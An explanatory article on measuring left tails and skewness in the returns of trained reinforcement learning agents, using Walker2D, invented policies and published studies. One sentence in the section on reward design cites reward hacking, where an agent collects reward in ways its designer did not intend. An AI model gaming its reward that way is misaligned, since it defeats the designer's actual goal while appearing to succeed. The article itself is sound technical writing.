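# Skewness and left tails in the returns of trained reinforcement learning agents

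## Returns, policies and the several distributions of return

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program called the agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Researchers usually judge the result by the average total reward over many attempts, which can hide occasional failures. A robot that walks fast but falls over once in twenty attempts can have the same average as a slightly slower robot that never falls. Their distributions of total reward differ at the low end, called the left tail. Skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, is one way to describe that tail, and researchers have proposed several others.

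Those measures are hard to compare because researchers use "return distribution" to mean at least four different things. An agent can have a long left tail in one of these distributions and none in another.

### A walking robot

The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* is a standard test task: a simulated robot with a torso and two legs, which moves in a vertical plane. Time advances in steps of 0.008 seconds. At each step the agent receives an observation of 17 numbers, namely the torso's height and tilt, the six joint angles, and nine velocities. It responds with an action, six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the joints. The simulator works out how the body moves, and the reward for the step is

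reward = 1 + forward speed (metres per second) − 0.001 × (sum of the six squared action values).

The 1 is a bonus for staying upright. The last term discourages violent movements, though only slightly, since it never exceeds 0.006.

An episode is one attempt. It ends after 1,000 steps (eight simulated seconds), or earlier if the robot falls. The robot counts as fallen when the torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2 metres or its tilt passes one radian, about 57 degrees. The return is the sum of the rewards in the episode. A robot that walks steadily at 2 metres per second receives a reward of about 3 per step, for a return near 3,000. If it walks just as fast but falls at step 300, its return is about 900. The task does not penalise the fall itself, and the robot only loses the rewards from the remaining steps. A fall at step 950 therefore leaves a return of about 2,850, close to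 that of a full episode.

Many algorithms use a discounted return internally, in which later rewards count for less. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* defines both the discounted and undiscounted return and notes that practice often mixes them. The choice strongly affects the tails. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, each step's reward counts 1% less than that of the step before. The complete walk then has a discounted return of about 300 from its starting point, and the walk that ends at step 300 has one of about 285. The fall therefore reduces the undiscounted return by 70% but the discounted return by only 5%. "Return" below means the undiscounted sum unless the text says otherwise.

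### Policies, training runs and checkpoints

A policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. In deep reinforcement learning, the rule is a neural network whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, usually written θ. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro et al., 2023) used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each. For Walker2D, which has 17 inputs and six outputs, such a network has about 72,000 parameters. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic policy draws the action at random according to probabilities it outputs. A rollout is one complete run of a policy in its environment, with the parameters frozen.

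Training starts from random parameters. The algorithm collects experience, uses a batch of it to compute a small change to θ (an update), and repeats this many thousands of times. The whole process is called a training run. Its random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so changing the seed changes the initial parameters and the exploratory actions. During a run, researchers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. Rahn and colleagues studied three algorithms and saved ten checkpoints per run. They trained two of the algorithms for one million steps, saving checkpoints at 50,000 steps and every 100,000 steps after that, and trained the third for 60 million steps. Each checkpoint is a separate policy that walks and falls differently.

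Four algorithms or algorithm families recur in work on return distributions. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) collects new experience with its current, stochastic policy before each round of updates and limits how much each round can change the policy. Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3) trains a deterministic policy from a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which it draws small random samples called minibatches. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also uses a replay buffer, but its policy is stochastic and its training objective includes a bonus for varied actions. All three train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return still to come. The deep Q-network (DQN) and its descendants suit tasks with a short list of possible actions, such as button presses. The network estimates the return that would follow each action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate.

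The tasks come mostly from five collections:

- MuJoCo Gym is the usual name for Walker2D and its relatives, among them Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, which run on the physics simulator MuJoCo; current versions use the standard interface of *Gymnasium* (2024), an open-source library.
- Brax is a simulator for graphics chips and similar hardware, in which Freeman, Frey and colleagues (2021), in *Brax*, rebuilt tasks of the same kind so that many can run in parallel. The developers of Brax now direct users to a newer collection, MuJoCo Playground.
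- The DeepMind Control Suite also consists of simulated bodies, but with different rewards and starting positions, and a fall in its walking tasks does not end the episode.
- Atari means the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of Atari 2600 games such as Breakout and Seaquest in which the agent presses buttons and the return is normally the game score.
- Safety-Gymnasium consists largely of robot navigation tasks with a separate cost signal for unsafe events, such as entering a hazard.

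### Histograms, modes and quantiles

Suppose someone runs a trained walker 1,000 times. In 950 rollouts it stays up and earns returns between 2,900 and 3,100; in the other 50 it falls and earns between 200 and 1,500. A histogram divides the range of returns into intervals of equal width, called bins, and counts the rollouts in each. A histogram of these returns would have tall bars around 3,000 and short bars far to the left.

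The mode is the most common value. Returns like these are rarely exactly equal, so the mode has to be estimated. Rahn and colleagues divided the returns into 100 bins and took the midpoint of the fullest one. In the example, each bin is 29 wide, and the mode lies within the cluster of successful walks, however low the returns from the falls are.

The α-quantile is the value with a fraction α of the outcomes at or below it, so the median is the 0.5-quantile. Here the 0.01-quantile is the return of the tenth-worst rollout, which is a fall, and the 0.05-quantile is at the boundary between the falls and the walks.

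### Four distributions under one name

The four distributions differ in what an experimenter holds constant and what chance is free to change.

| Distribution | Stays fixed | Varies at random | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout returns | The policy's parameters | Starting position, noise in the environment, sampled actions | How dependable is this finished policy? |
| Post-update returns | The parameters before the update | The data behind one training update | How close is this policy to policies that fail? |
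| Final scores across training runs | Algorithm, settings and task | Initial parameters, exploration, the task, sometimes the hardware | What will another training run produce? |
| Predicted returns | The present state and action, and the policy followed afterwards | Rewards, later states and later actions | What could follow from this action? |

The rollout return distribution matters most to someone about to use a policy. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) lists the sources of its spread: random starting positions, dynamics in which one action can have several outcomes, and noise in observations, actions, rewards or parameters. Some of these affect all policies alike, such as a faulty sensor that adds constant noise to the reward and so widens every policy's distribution by the same amount. The effect of a small disturbance at the start can depend on the policy, since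 it may topple one gait but not another. The distribution also depends on how the experimenter runs the policy. A saved SAC network has one rollout distribution with random action sampling and another without it, and Flageat and colleagues switched sampling off for their evaluations.

Rahn and colleagues sampled the post-update return distribution by taking a checkpoint θ, applying one random update, running the new policy once and recording its return. They then went back to θ and repeated the procedure with a different random update. The new parameters are θ′ = u(θ, X), where u is the algorithm's update rule and X is its random input. For TD3 and SAC, X is the choice of minibatch, which is 256 steps from a replay buffer that can hold a million. For PPO, X is a fresh batch of experience collected by a randomly perturbed copy of the policy. Going back to θ each time is essential because in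 ordinary training every update begins where the last one ended. A jagged learning curve therefore reflects single draws from a long series of different post-update distributions. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) accordingly treats variation over time within a run separately from variation across runs and across rollouts of a fixed policy.

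Final scores across training runs describe an algorithm rather than any single policy. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, note that even a fixed seed may not make a run repeatable, because some GPU computations vary between executions. Changing the seed can have a large effect. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten HalfCheetah agents with the same algorithm and settings but different seeds. When they split the agents into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed enough to look like results from two different algorithms (p = 0.0016).

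The distribution of scores across training runs is easily confused with the distribution of returns across rollouts. In the Atari study by Agarwal and colleagues, each run's score was an average over 100 episodes. A walker that earns 3,000 in 95 episodes and 900 in five would enter such a comparison as a single score of 2,895, which would hide its falls. Conversely, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) warn in *Let's Play Again* that a handful of games per seed can suggest differences between seeds when every seed has produced a policy with the same wide spread of returns.

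The predicted return distribution is part of the learning machinery. An ordinary critic estimates one number, the expected return after taking action a in state s. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to estimate the whole distribution, Z(s, a), through the relation

Z(s, a) = R + γ Z(S′, A′),

where R is the next reward, γ the discount factor, and S′ and A′ the next state and action. The equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. Their algorithm C51, a descendant of DQN, represents Z by 51 probabilities attached to evenly spaced returns from −10 to 10. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the motivation, two actions can have equal expected returns and very different risks. In the game Space Invaders, C51 put substantial probability on a return of zero for three actions that fired the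 laser too early and eventually lost the game, while the safe actions had no such lump.

These predictions are discounted estimates, and they can be wide for reasons unrelated to the game. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised to find broad, nearly bell-shaped predictions even though their Atari emulator is deterministic. They attributed this to the way the algorithm handles discounting on its fixed grid of returns. A left tail in a critic's output is therefore only weak evidence that the policy actually collapses, and rollouts are needed to check whether it does.

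Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, distinguish predicted returns, which reflect chance in the environment, from post-update returns, which reflect chance in the learning process. They add that these two kinds of chance affect each other during training. Random events in the environment change the data available for updates, and updates change which parts of the environment the agent visits.

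### No spread across rollouts, wide spread after an update

If the policy is deterministic, the simulator has no noise and the starting position never changes, every rollout is identical. The first observation fixes the first action, which fixes the second observation, and so on to the end of the episode. The rollout return distribution is therefore concentrated at a single value, with a standard deviation of zero and no left tail.

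The post-update distribution can be wide even when the current policy earns the same return in every rollout. Suppose one parameter θ controls the robot's stride. Up to θ = 1, the robot completes the episode with a return of 3,000; above 1, it overbalances at step 300 and earns 900. A policy at θ = 0.91 therefore earns 3,000 every time. If a training update shifts θ by a random amount, uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1, there is a 5% chance that the shift exceeds 0.09 and takes θ past 1. The post-update return is then 900 in 5% of cases and 3,000 in the rest, with a mean of 2,895 and a standard deviation of about 458. A policy at θ = 0.5 has the same rollout returns, but no single update can make the robot fall.

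Rahn and colleagues used deterministic dynamics, deterministic actions and a fixed starting state, so the update was the only source of chance. Two SAC policies for the one-legged Hopper robot had similar average returns, but across 10,000 random updates to each, one policy's returns had a thick left tail while the other's were tightly clustered.

Most benchmarks do not start out so clean. Walker2D shifts each starting position and velocity by a random amount of up to 0.005, and newer versions of the Atari environment ignore the agent's chosen action on a quarter of frames, precisely to introduce chance. If an experimenter lets such noise in while measuring post-update returns, the two kinds of spread add up. For a return G and updated parameters θ′,

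Var(G) = E[Var(G | θ′)] + Var(E[G | θ′]).

The variance of all the returns equals the average rollout variance of the updated policies plus the variance of their mean returns. One return per updated policy is not enough to separate these two terms. The experimenter has to either remove the environment's noise, as Rahn and colleagues did, or run each updated policy several times.

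## What the mean and standard deviation leave out

Three invented policies show how much the mean and standard deviation of the return leave open. Each policy has only two possible returns:

- The rare-collapse policy earns 1,000 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise.
- The even-spread policy earns 890.5 or 1,089.5 with equal probability.
- The rare-windfall policy earns 980 with probability 0.99 and 1,980 otherwise.

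All three have a mean of 990. For the rare-collapse policy this is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 0, and for the rare-windfall policy 0.99 × 980 + 0.01 × 1,980. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The rare-collapse policy usually lands 10 above its mean and occasionally 990 below it, so

variance = 0.99 × 10² + 0.01 × 990² = 99 + 9,801 = 9,900,

and the standard deviation is √9,900, or 99.5. The rare-windfall policy usually lands 10 below its mean and occasionally 990 above it, which gives the same sum. The even-spread policy is always 99.5 away from its mean. Yet only the rare-collapse policy ever collapses. The worst episode of the even-spread policy still earns 890.5.

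The mean and standard deviation do limit how often a policy can collapse. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + k²) of outcomes can lie k or more standard deviations below the mean. A policy with a mean return of 990 and a standard deviation of 99.5 can therefore score 0 or less in at most 1% of episodes, because 0 is 9.95 standard deviations below the mean. The rare-collapse policy is exactly at that limit. A reader who assumes that "990 ± 99.5" describes a normal distribution would put the chance below one in 10²².

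The rare-collapse and rare-windfall distributions are mirror images about 990, so any measure of spread that treats high and low deviations alike gives them the same value. Distinguishing them requires a measure that accounts for the direction of deviations, such as skewness, which is negative for the rare-collapse policy and positive for the rare-windfall policy.

### How robust statistics hide the collapse

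Some evaluators use robust statistics, which change little when a few values are extreme. The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance from the 0.25-quantile to the 0.75-quantile. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the values from their median. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the values and averages the rest.

| Policy | Mean | Standard deviation | IQR | MAD | Interquartile mean | Chance of a return below 500 |
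|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-collapse | 990 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Even-spread | 990 | 99.5 | 199 | 99.5 | 990 | 0% |
| Rare-windfall | 990 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 | 980 | 0% |

By these figures, the rare-collapse policy looks perfectly steady and has the highest typical score. With two possible returns, the IQR and the interquartile mean do not change until collapses make up about a quarter of episodes, and the MAD does not change until they make up half.

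Flageat and colleagues proposed the MAD, with the IQR as an alternative, for measuring how much a policy's return varies between rollouts. Their motivating example is a robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs 15% of the time. If all the good breakfasts earn one return and all the burnt ones another, the MAD and IQR are both zero. They also proposed the lower confidence bound, a score equal to the mean return minus α times the MAD, where the user picks α according to how much consistency matters. The rare-collapse policy scores 990 at any α, while the even-spread policy scores 890.5 at α = 1. Raising α out of caution therefore favours the policy that collapses. Flageat and colleagues also tried the standard deviation in place of the MAD, and on that score all three policies tie.

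Agarwal and colleagues had good reasons to recommend the interquartile mean for comparing algorithms on very little data. Researchers commonly make only 3 to 10 training runs per task, because five runs on each of 50-odd Atari games take more than 1,000 GPU-days. With so few runs, one unusual score can decide a comparison. On the game James Bond, two algorithms reached normalised scores above 50, where 1 is the level of an average human, which pulled up their means for the whole set of games. The median has the opposite weakness, since an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. The interquartile mean is a compromise between the mean and the median, and its confidence intervals are much narrower than the median's.

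Flageat and colleagues gave a similar reason for the MAD: evaluators run a policy only a limited number of times, and a few outliers can distort the estimate of its spread. In a comparison of algorithms, an outlying training run may be an accident of one game or one seed. But when a frozen policy falls over in 3 of 256 rollouts, someone checking its reliability wants to count those falls, and the interquartile mean would drop them along with the rest of the 64 lowest returns. Rollout data are also less scarce, since another rollout takes one episode and another Atari training run takes roughly four GPU-days.

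Two other tools that Agarwal and colleagues recommended do reflect the lowest scores when applied to rollouts. A performance profile plots the fraction of scores above each threshold. For the rare-collapse policy, that fraction is 99% at every threshold from 0 up to 1,000, so the missing 1% is visible at the far left of the plot. The optimality gap is the average shortfall below a chosen target. With a target of 800, it is 8 for the rare-collapse policy and zero for the other two policies.

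### The case against relying on the mean

Robust statistics are not intended to measure everything. The mean is easier to defend as a sufficient summary, because the agent was trained to maximise expected return. The argument that the mean is still not enough has three premises.

Failures matter to whoever uses a policy, beyond their effect on the average return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of one policy that reliably earns 5 and another that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second has a higher mean, 5.5, but many people would still choose the first.

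The argument also needs the premise that rewards often charge too little for failure. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher return. For a finer test they looked for the break-even point, the success probability p at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

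return(parked) = p × return(arrival) + (1 − p) × return(crash).

They converted each p into kilometres per crash and compared it with accident figures for human drivers. Under every one of the nine rewards, a car could crash more often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still score better than a parked one. Even the strictest reward approved a crash rate 2,000 times their rough estimate for such drivers. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety is beside the point.)

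*Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a wheeled robot with a reward of +500 for reaching the goal and −500 for a crash, sized "so that safety clearly dominates". The penalty is much larger than the small bonuses for movement, but only as large as the reward for reaching the goal. Since a robot that stands still earns nothing, the break-even crash rate is about 50%. In Walker2D, a robot that stands still for the full 1,000 steps earns about 1,000, while one that walks at 2 metres per second and falls at step 500 earns about 1,500. At the same speed, a robot that falls at step 300 in 95% of episodes and completes the other 5% averages 1,005, slightly more than the one that stands still. This trade-off is sensible for a simulation meant to produce walking, but it means that a high mean on this task is no evidence of safety.

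The last premise is that a deployed agent may not last long enough for good and bad episodes to balance out. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where the robot has a 1% chance of being destroyed by someone on each trip. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80. But a robot that always goes through the crowd has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

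### The expected-utility objection

A defender of the mean can accept the examples and argue that the reward is at fault. If a collapse is worse than losing 1,000 points, the designer should give it a lower return. Suppose one collapse does as much harm as 100 successful episodes do good. A collapsed episode should then return −100,000, and the mean of the rare-collapse policy becomes 0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 100,000 = −10. The even-spread policy still has a mean of 990, so comparing the means is enough to reject the policy that collapses. On this view, if 0 was the right return for a collapse, the two policies were equally good and no tail measure was needed.

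This is the reasoning of expected-utility theory, and reinforcement learning has its own version. The reward hypothesis holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent observes and does. Four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility:

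- Completeness: for any two distributions A and B, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. (The break-even test of Knox and colleagues relies on this condition.)

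Preferences that meet all four are equivalent to maximising the expected value of some utility function u. But u applies to whole histories, and an agent collects its reward one step at a time. Bowling and colleagues therefore added a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Placing the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), whatever the histories are. They proved that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there is a reward r and a discount γ for which

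u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

and expected u ranks the distributions correctly. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reached a similar result: an ordinary sum of rewards is enough only if preferences satisfy an additivity condition on top of the first four.

So the objection is sound if the goal meets the conditions and the designer has found the right r. Replies to it dispute one of these two assumptions.

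### Rewards in practice, and goals that break the conditions

In practice, designers rarely have the right reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still lists reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in ways its designer did not intend, as a recurring failure of reward design. All eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error.

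Designers may also keep penalties low on purpose, because an unskilled agent that receives the full penalty for every crash may correctly learn not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true size as the agent improves. Anyone who evaluates a policy on a standard benchmark has to use the benchmark's reward, but can also count collapses separately, which gives a check that does not depend on the size of the penalty. This check is consistent with the expected-utility principle, since a better reward would make it unnecessary.

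Risk aversion is a harder case for the objection. Skalse and Abate proved that a reward based only on the current state and action cannot express it. Such a reward can rescale or shift the return, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it cannot make each extra point of return count for less. Their result applies when the reward must rank all policies correctly. Some reward always meets the weaker requirement of making one chosen deterministic policy come out best. They consider the stricter requirement more relevant because training in complex tasks seldom finds the best policy, so the order of the imperfect ones matters.

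Bowling and colleagues illustrate the source of the difficulty with an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. Its goal is a high mean total with a penalty on variance. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose whichever reward it did not get before, so that the total is always 1. The right choice then depends on the past, which violates the fifth condition. Including the past in the state fixes this. In Walker2D, that would mean adding the return so far to the 17 numbers the robot observes. The expected-utility position then still holds, but it requires a reward and a state that the standard benchmarks do not have.

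Limits on failure are even harder to handle. If a regulator wants the highest mean return among policies that collapse in at most 0.5% of episodes, a safe policy that always earns 500 beats the rare-collapse policy, which exceeds the limit. But the order reverses if a fair coin is flipped before each episode to determine whether to run the even-spread policy instead. The mixture with the rare-collapse policy collapses in 0.5% of episodes, which is within the limit, and averages 990, while the mixture with the safe policy averages 745. Independence forbids this reversal. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can violate both independence and continuity.

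One can conclude either that the regulator is irrational or that the conditions are too narrow. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that the reward hypothesis excludes any goal whose values someone declines to compare or trade off. A cap on the failure rate is a common, practical goal, and Safety-Gymnasium has a separate cost signal to support such goals. An evaluator with such a cap needs to know the failure rate itself, whatever the mean is.

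### What one agent experiences over time

A reward process is ergodic if the average over many agents at one moment equals the average for a single agent over unlimited time. When the two averages differ, the expected return may not describe what happens to any individual agent.

In the standard example, a betting game, an agent starts with 100 and tosses a fair coin each round. Heads adds 50% to its wealth and tails removes 40%, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. After two rounds the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but only one of them is above the starting point. Over a long game heads and tails come up about equally often, and each pair multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. Almost every agent eventually loses nearly all its wealth, while an ever-smaller fraction become so rich that the mean keeps rising.

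In an earlier paper, *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), Baumann, Noorani and colleagues trained PPO on a version of this game in which the agent chooses what fraction of its wealth to bet. They ran the trained policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds. The median final wealth was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. When they instead rewarded the agent for the change in the logarithm of its wealth, the median rose to 5,645 and the mean to 15,883. However, a million further runs showed that the first policy had the higher expected return, with a mean of about 48,000 because of a few enormous wins. In theory, an agent maximises its expected wealth by betting everything each round, and the expected logarithm of its wealth by betting a quarter of it.

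Economists have answered that none of this affects expected utility theory. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, point out that the theory ranks probability distributions and applies to a single decision by one person, without averaging over people or time. They also constructed a case in which maximizing the long-run growth rate leads to an absurd choice. Someone with $10,000 chooses between two options for three rounds. Option A always divides wealth by 1,000 in each round. Option B multiplies it by 10 in each round, except for a 0.01% chance of dividing it by 10 to the power 200,000. Option A has the higher average growth rate because the tiny risk of ruin in option B outweighs everything else in the average. Yet option A leaves a fraction of a cent, while option B leaves $10 million with a probability above 99.9%.

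Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, adds that in a standard investment problem, maximising growth gives the same answer as expected utility only if utility is the logarithm of wealth. The two sides agree on more of the mathematics than that title suggests. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), written from the ergodicity side, expresses the growth rate as the expected change in a transformed version of wealth. They disagree about whether the transformation comes from the dynamics of the game or from the person's tastes. On either view, the mean of the untransformed return was the wrong number to maximise. *Beyond expected value* (2025) combines the two criteria, weighting the growth rate by λ and the conventional expected return by 1 − λ.

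The delivery robot is a weaker case against the mean. Expected return favours the direct, crowded route only if each trip counts as a separate episode. Over a whole deployment, the expected total for the direct route is at most 8,910 points, because the robot completes 99 trips on average before someone destroys it. Over the same number of trips, the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip onwards. A defender of expected return can therefore correct the error by treating the whole deployment as one episode.

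For most benchmark tasks, the problem does not arise between episodes. The simulator resets a fallen robot before the next episode, so a single robot with the rare-collapse policy will average 990 in the long run, just as a thousand such robots would. The argument from non-ergodic rewards matters when a failure affects what happens afterwards. If the first collapse ended the deployment, the rare-collapse policy would earn 99,000 on average over its lifetime. The even-spread policy would average that total after 100 episodes and keep earning. Baumann and colleagues list measuring how non-ergodic the usual benchmarks are as an open problem.

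## What skewness measures and where it misleads

The rare-collapse, even-spread and rare-windfall policies have the same standard deviation because squaring a deviation removes its sign. Cubing keeps the sign: 10³ is 1,000 and (−10)³ is −1,000. Skewness averages the cubed deviations from the mean and divides by the cube of the standard deviation, so the result has no units. For a return G with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

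skewness = E[(G − μ)³] / σ³.

The rare-collapse policy's deviations of 10 and −990 give

E[(G − μ)³] = 0.99 × 10³ + 0.01 × (−990)³ = 990 − 9,702,990 = −9,702,000.

The cube of its standard deviation is about 985,000, which gives a skewness of −9.85. The rare-windfall policy's deviations all have the opposite sign, so its skewness is +9.85. The even-spread policy's two deviations are equal and opposite, so their cubes cancel and its skewness is 0.

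### The cube and the sign

Cubing deviations from the mean gives distant values enormous weight. The rare-collapse policy's deviations above and below the mean balance exactly before cubing, since 0.99 × 10 and 0.01 × 990 are both 9.9. When the deviations are squared, the collapses contribute 99 times as much as the successes, and when they are cubed, 9,801 times as much. The skewness therefore depends almost entirely on the 1% of episodes that collapse.

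Skewness does not measure how bad an agent's rare low-return episodes are. Meer and Weeks (2024), in *Bounded distributions place limits on skewness and larger moments*, point out that skewness stays the same when every value is shifted by the same constant or multiplied by the same positive number. A policy that earns 1,000 in 99% of episodes and 999 in the rest therefore has a skewness of −9.85, even though its worst return is only 1 below its best.

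Negative skewness usually means the longer tail is on the left, but a skewness of zero does not rule out a left tail. For example, a policy that earns 1,000 in 98% of episodes, 0 in 1% and 2,000 in 1% has a skewness of 0 because its collapses to 0 and its windfalls of 2,000 cancel. It still collapses as often as the rare-collapse policy.

The sign of the skewness also can't be inferred from comparing the mean with the median. Many textbooks teach that negative skewness puts the mean below the median, which is true of the rare-collapse policy (mean 990, median 1,000). Cox (2010) gives a small counterexample in *Speaking Stata*, a tutorial on skewness and kurtosis. Its mirror image is the seven scores 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, which have a mean, median and mode of 2 but a skewness of about −1.1.

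### Why a safer policy can look worse

Since negative skewness suggests a left tail, it is tempting to use it as a reliability score and prefer policies with values near zero. A task with only two results shows why this fails. Suppose a robot receives 1 for reaching its goal and 0 otherwise, and succeeds with probability p. Its mean is p and its variance p(1 − p). The third central moment, the top half of the skewness formula, is

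p(1 − p)³ − (1 − p)p³ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p),

and dividing by the cube of the standard deviation leaves

skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p)).

| Failure rate | Mean | Standard deviation | Third central moment | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.072 | −2.67 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0995 | −0.0097 | −9.85 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.0316 | −0.0010 | −31.6 |

The robot that fails half the time has the highest skewness in the table, and one that fails 99% of the time would have an even higher skewness of +9.85, so higher skewness doesn't mean better performance. A robot that never fails has undefined skewness, because its standard deviation is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. As the failure rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the third central moment shrinks towards zero, but the cube of the standard deviation shrinks faster, so the skewness becomes more negative.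 For a small failure rate f, the skewness is roughly −1/√f, so cutting a small failure rate by a factor of 100 makes the skewness about ten times more negative.

Returns with more than two possible values have the same problem. Meer and Weeks prove that when values cannot be negative, skewness is at least δ − 1/δ, where δ is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Skewness can therefore be strongly negative only when the standard deviation is fairly small relative to the mean. For the rare-collapse policy, δ is about 0.1005 and the lower bound is −9.85, so no policy with the same mean and standard deviation could have lower skewness without earning negative returns. The bound is −2.1 at δ = 0.4 and 0 at δ = 1. A policy with a mean and standard deviation of 1,000 thus cannot have negative skewness, though it may earn nothing in half of its episodes.

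Strongly negative skewness indicates a rare failure with a return far below the mean, relative to the policy's usual spread. By the same inequality, skewness cannot be lower than −2.67 if no return is more than three standard deviations below the mean. A skewness of −9.85 requires some return at least 9.95 standard deviations below the mean, and by Cantelli's inequality such returns occur in at most 1% of episodes.

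A policy with lower skewness is not necessarily worse, even when the means and standard deviations are equal. A policy that earns about 1,023 in 90% of episodes and 692 in the other 10% has the same mean (990) and standard deviation (99.5) as the rare-collapse policy, but its skewness is −2.67 rather than −9.85. Its bad episodes are ten times as common but much milder. Which policy is better depends on whether a return of 692 is a failure or only an inconvenience.

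Cox recounts that Karl Pearson, who introduced the term "skewness", used it for the mean minus the mode, divided by the standard deviation, rather than for the cubed formula. On the robot's task, Pearson's version is −0.33, −0.10 and −0.03 at failure rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, so safer policies do score closer to zero. But like the cubed formula, it doesn't change when returns are rescaled, so it doesn't measure how severe failures are.

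Skewness in the modern sense describes a distribution's shape, so a reader comparing policies by skewness also needs their means and failure rates. Rahn and colleagues plotted the skewness of each policy's post-update returns against the mean and found skewness "not directly interpretable as a numerical quantity".

### One failure among n returns

An evaluator rarely knows the true probabilities and has to calculate skewness from a sample. This adds a complication, because the size of the sample limits the result. Skewness calculated from n values, using the formula above with averages over the sample, cannot exceed

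(n − 2) / √(n − 1)

in size, whether positive or negative. Cox credits the proof to Wilkins in 1944, with an independent one by Kirby in 1974. The limit is 2.67 for ten values, 4.13 for 20, 9.85 for 100 and 31.6 for 1,000.

The skewness of a sample reaches its limit when all the values but one are equal, as when an evaluator sees a single failure among otherwise identical returns. The formula for this limit is the one for the two-result task with a failure rate of 1/n. The depth of the failure doesn't affect the skewness. If 99 rollouts earn 1,000 and one earns 0, the skewness is −9.85, and it would be the same if the last one earned 900.

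Skewness values from different sample sizes are therefore not comparable. One collapse in 100 rollouts gives −9.85 and one in 1,000 gives −31.6, although the second result suggests that the policy collapses less often. Rahn and colleagues avoided this by using 1,000 updates for every policy, so all their values had the same limit.

Even with a fixed sample size, the measured skewness varies by chance. In 100 rollouts of the rare-collapse policy, there is a 37% chance of no collapse, which leaves the skewness undefined, and a 37% chance of exactly one, which gives −9.85. There is an 18% chance of two collapses, which give −6.86, and three give −5.51. The more collapses a sample contains, the milder its skewness. If the successful returns vary a little, the skewness of a sample without any collapse reflects only the successes and may well be positive.

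Samples also tend to understate the skewness of long-tailed distributions. Cox simulated 10,000 samples of 50 values each from a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the values is normally distributed. The true skewness was 6.18, but the average sample skewness was only 2.62 and the largest was 6.73. The tail in this example is on the right, but reversing the sign of every value gives the same result for a left tail. The limit on sample skewness matters to anyone who evaluates a policy on ten episodes, because the result cannot be below −2.67, even if the true value is −31.6. Pearson published a slightly looser version of the limit in 1916 but dismissed it as having no practical importance.

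The skewness value also depends slightly on the software. Excel and several statistics packages multiply the sample skewness by √(n(n − 1))/(n − 2) to reduce bias. With this correction, one failure among n otherwise equal returns gives a skewness of exactly −√n. For 100 rollouts, that is −10 instead of −9.85.

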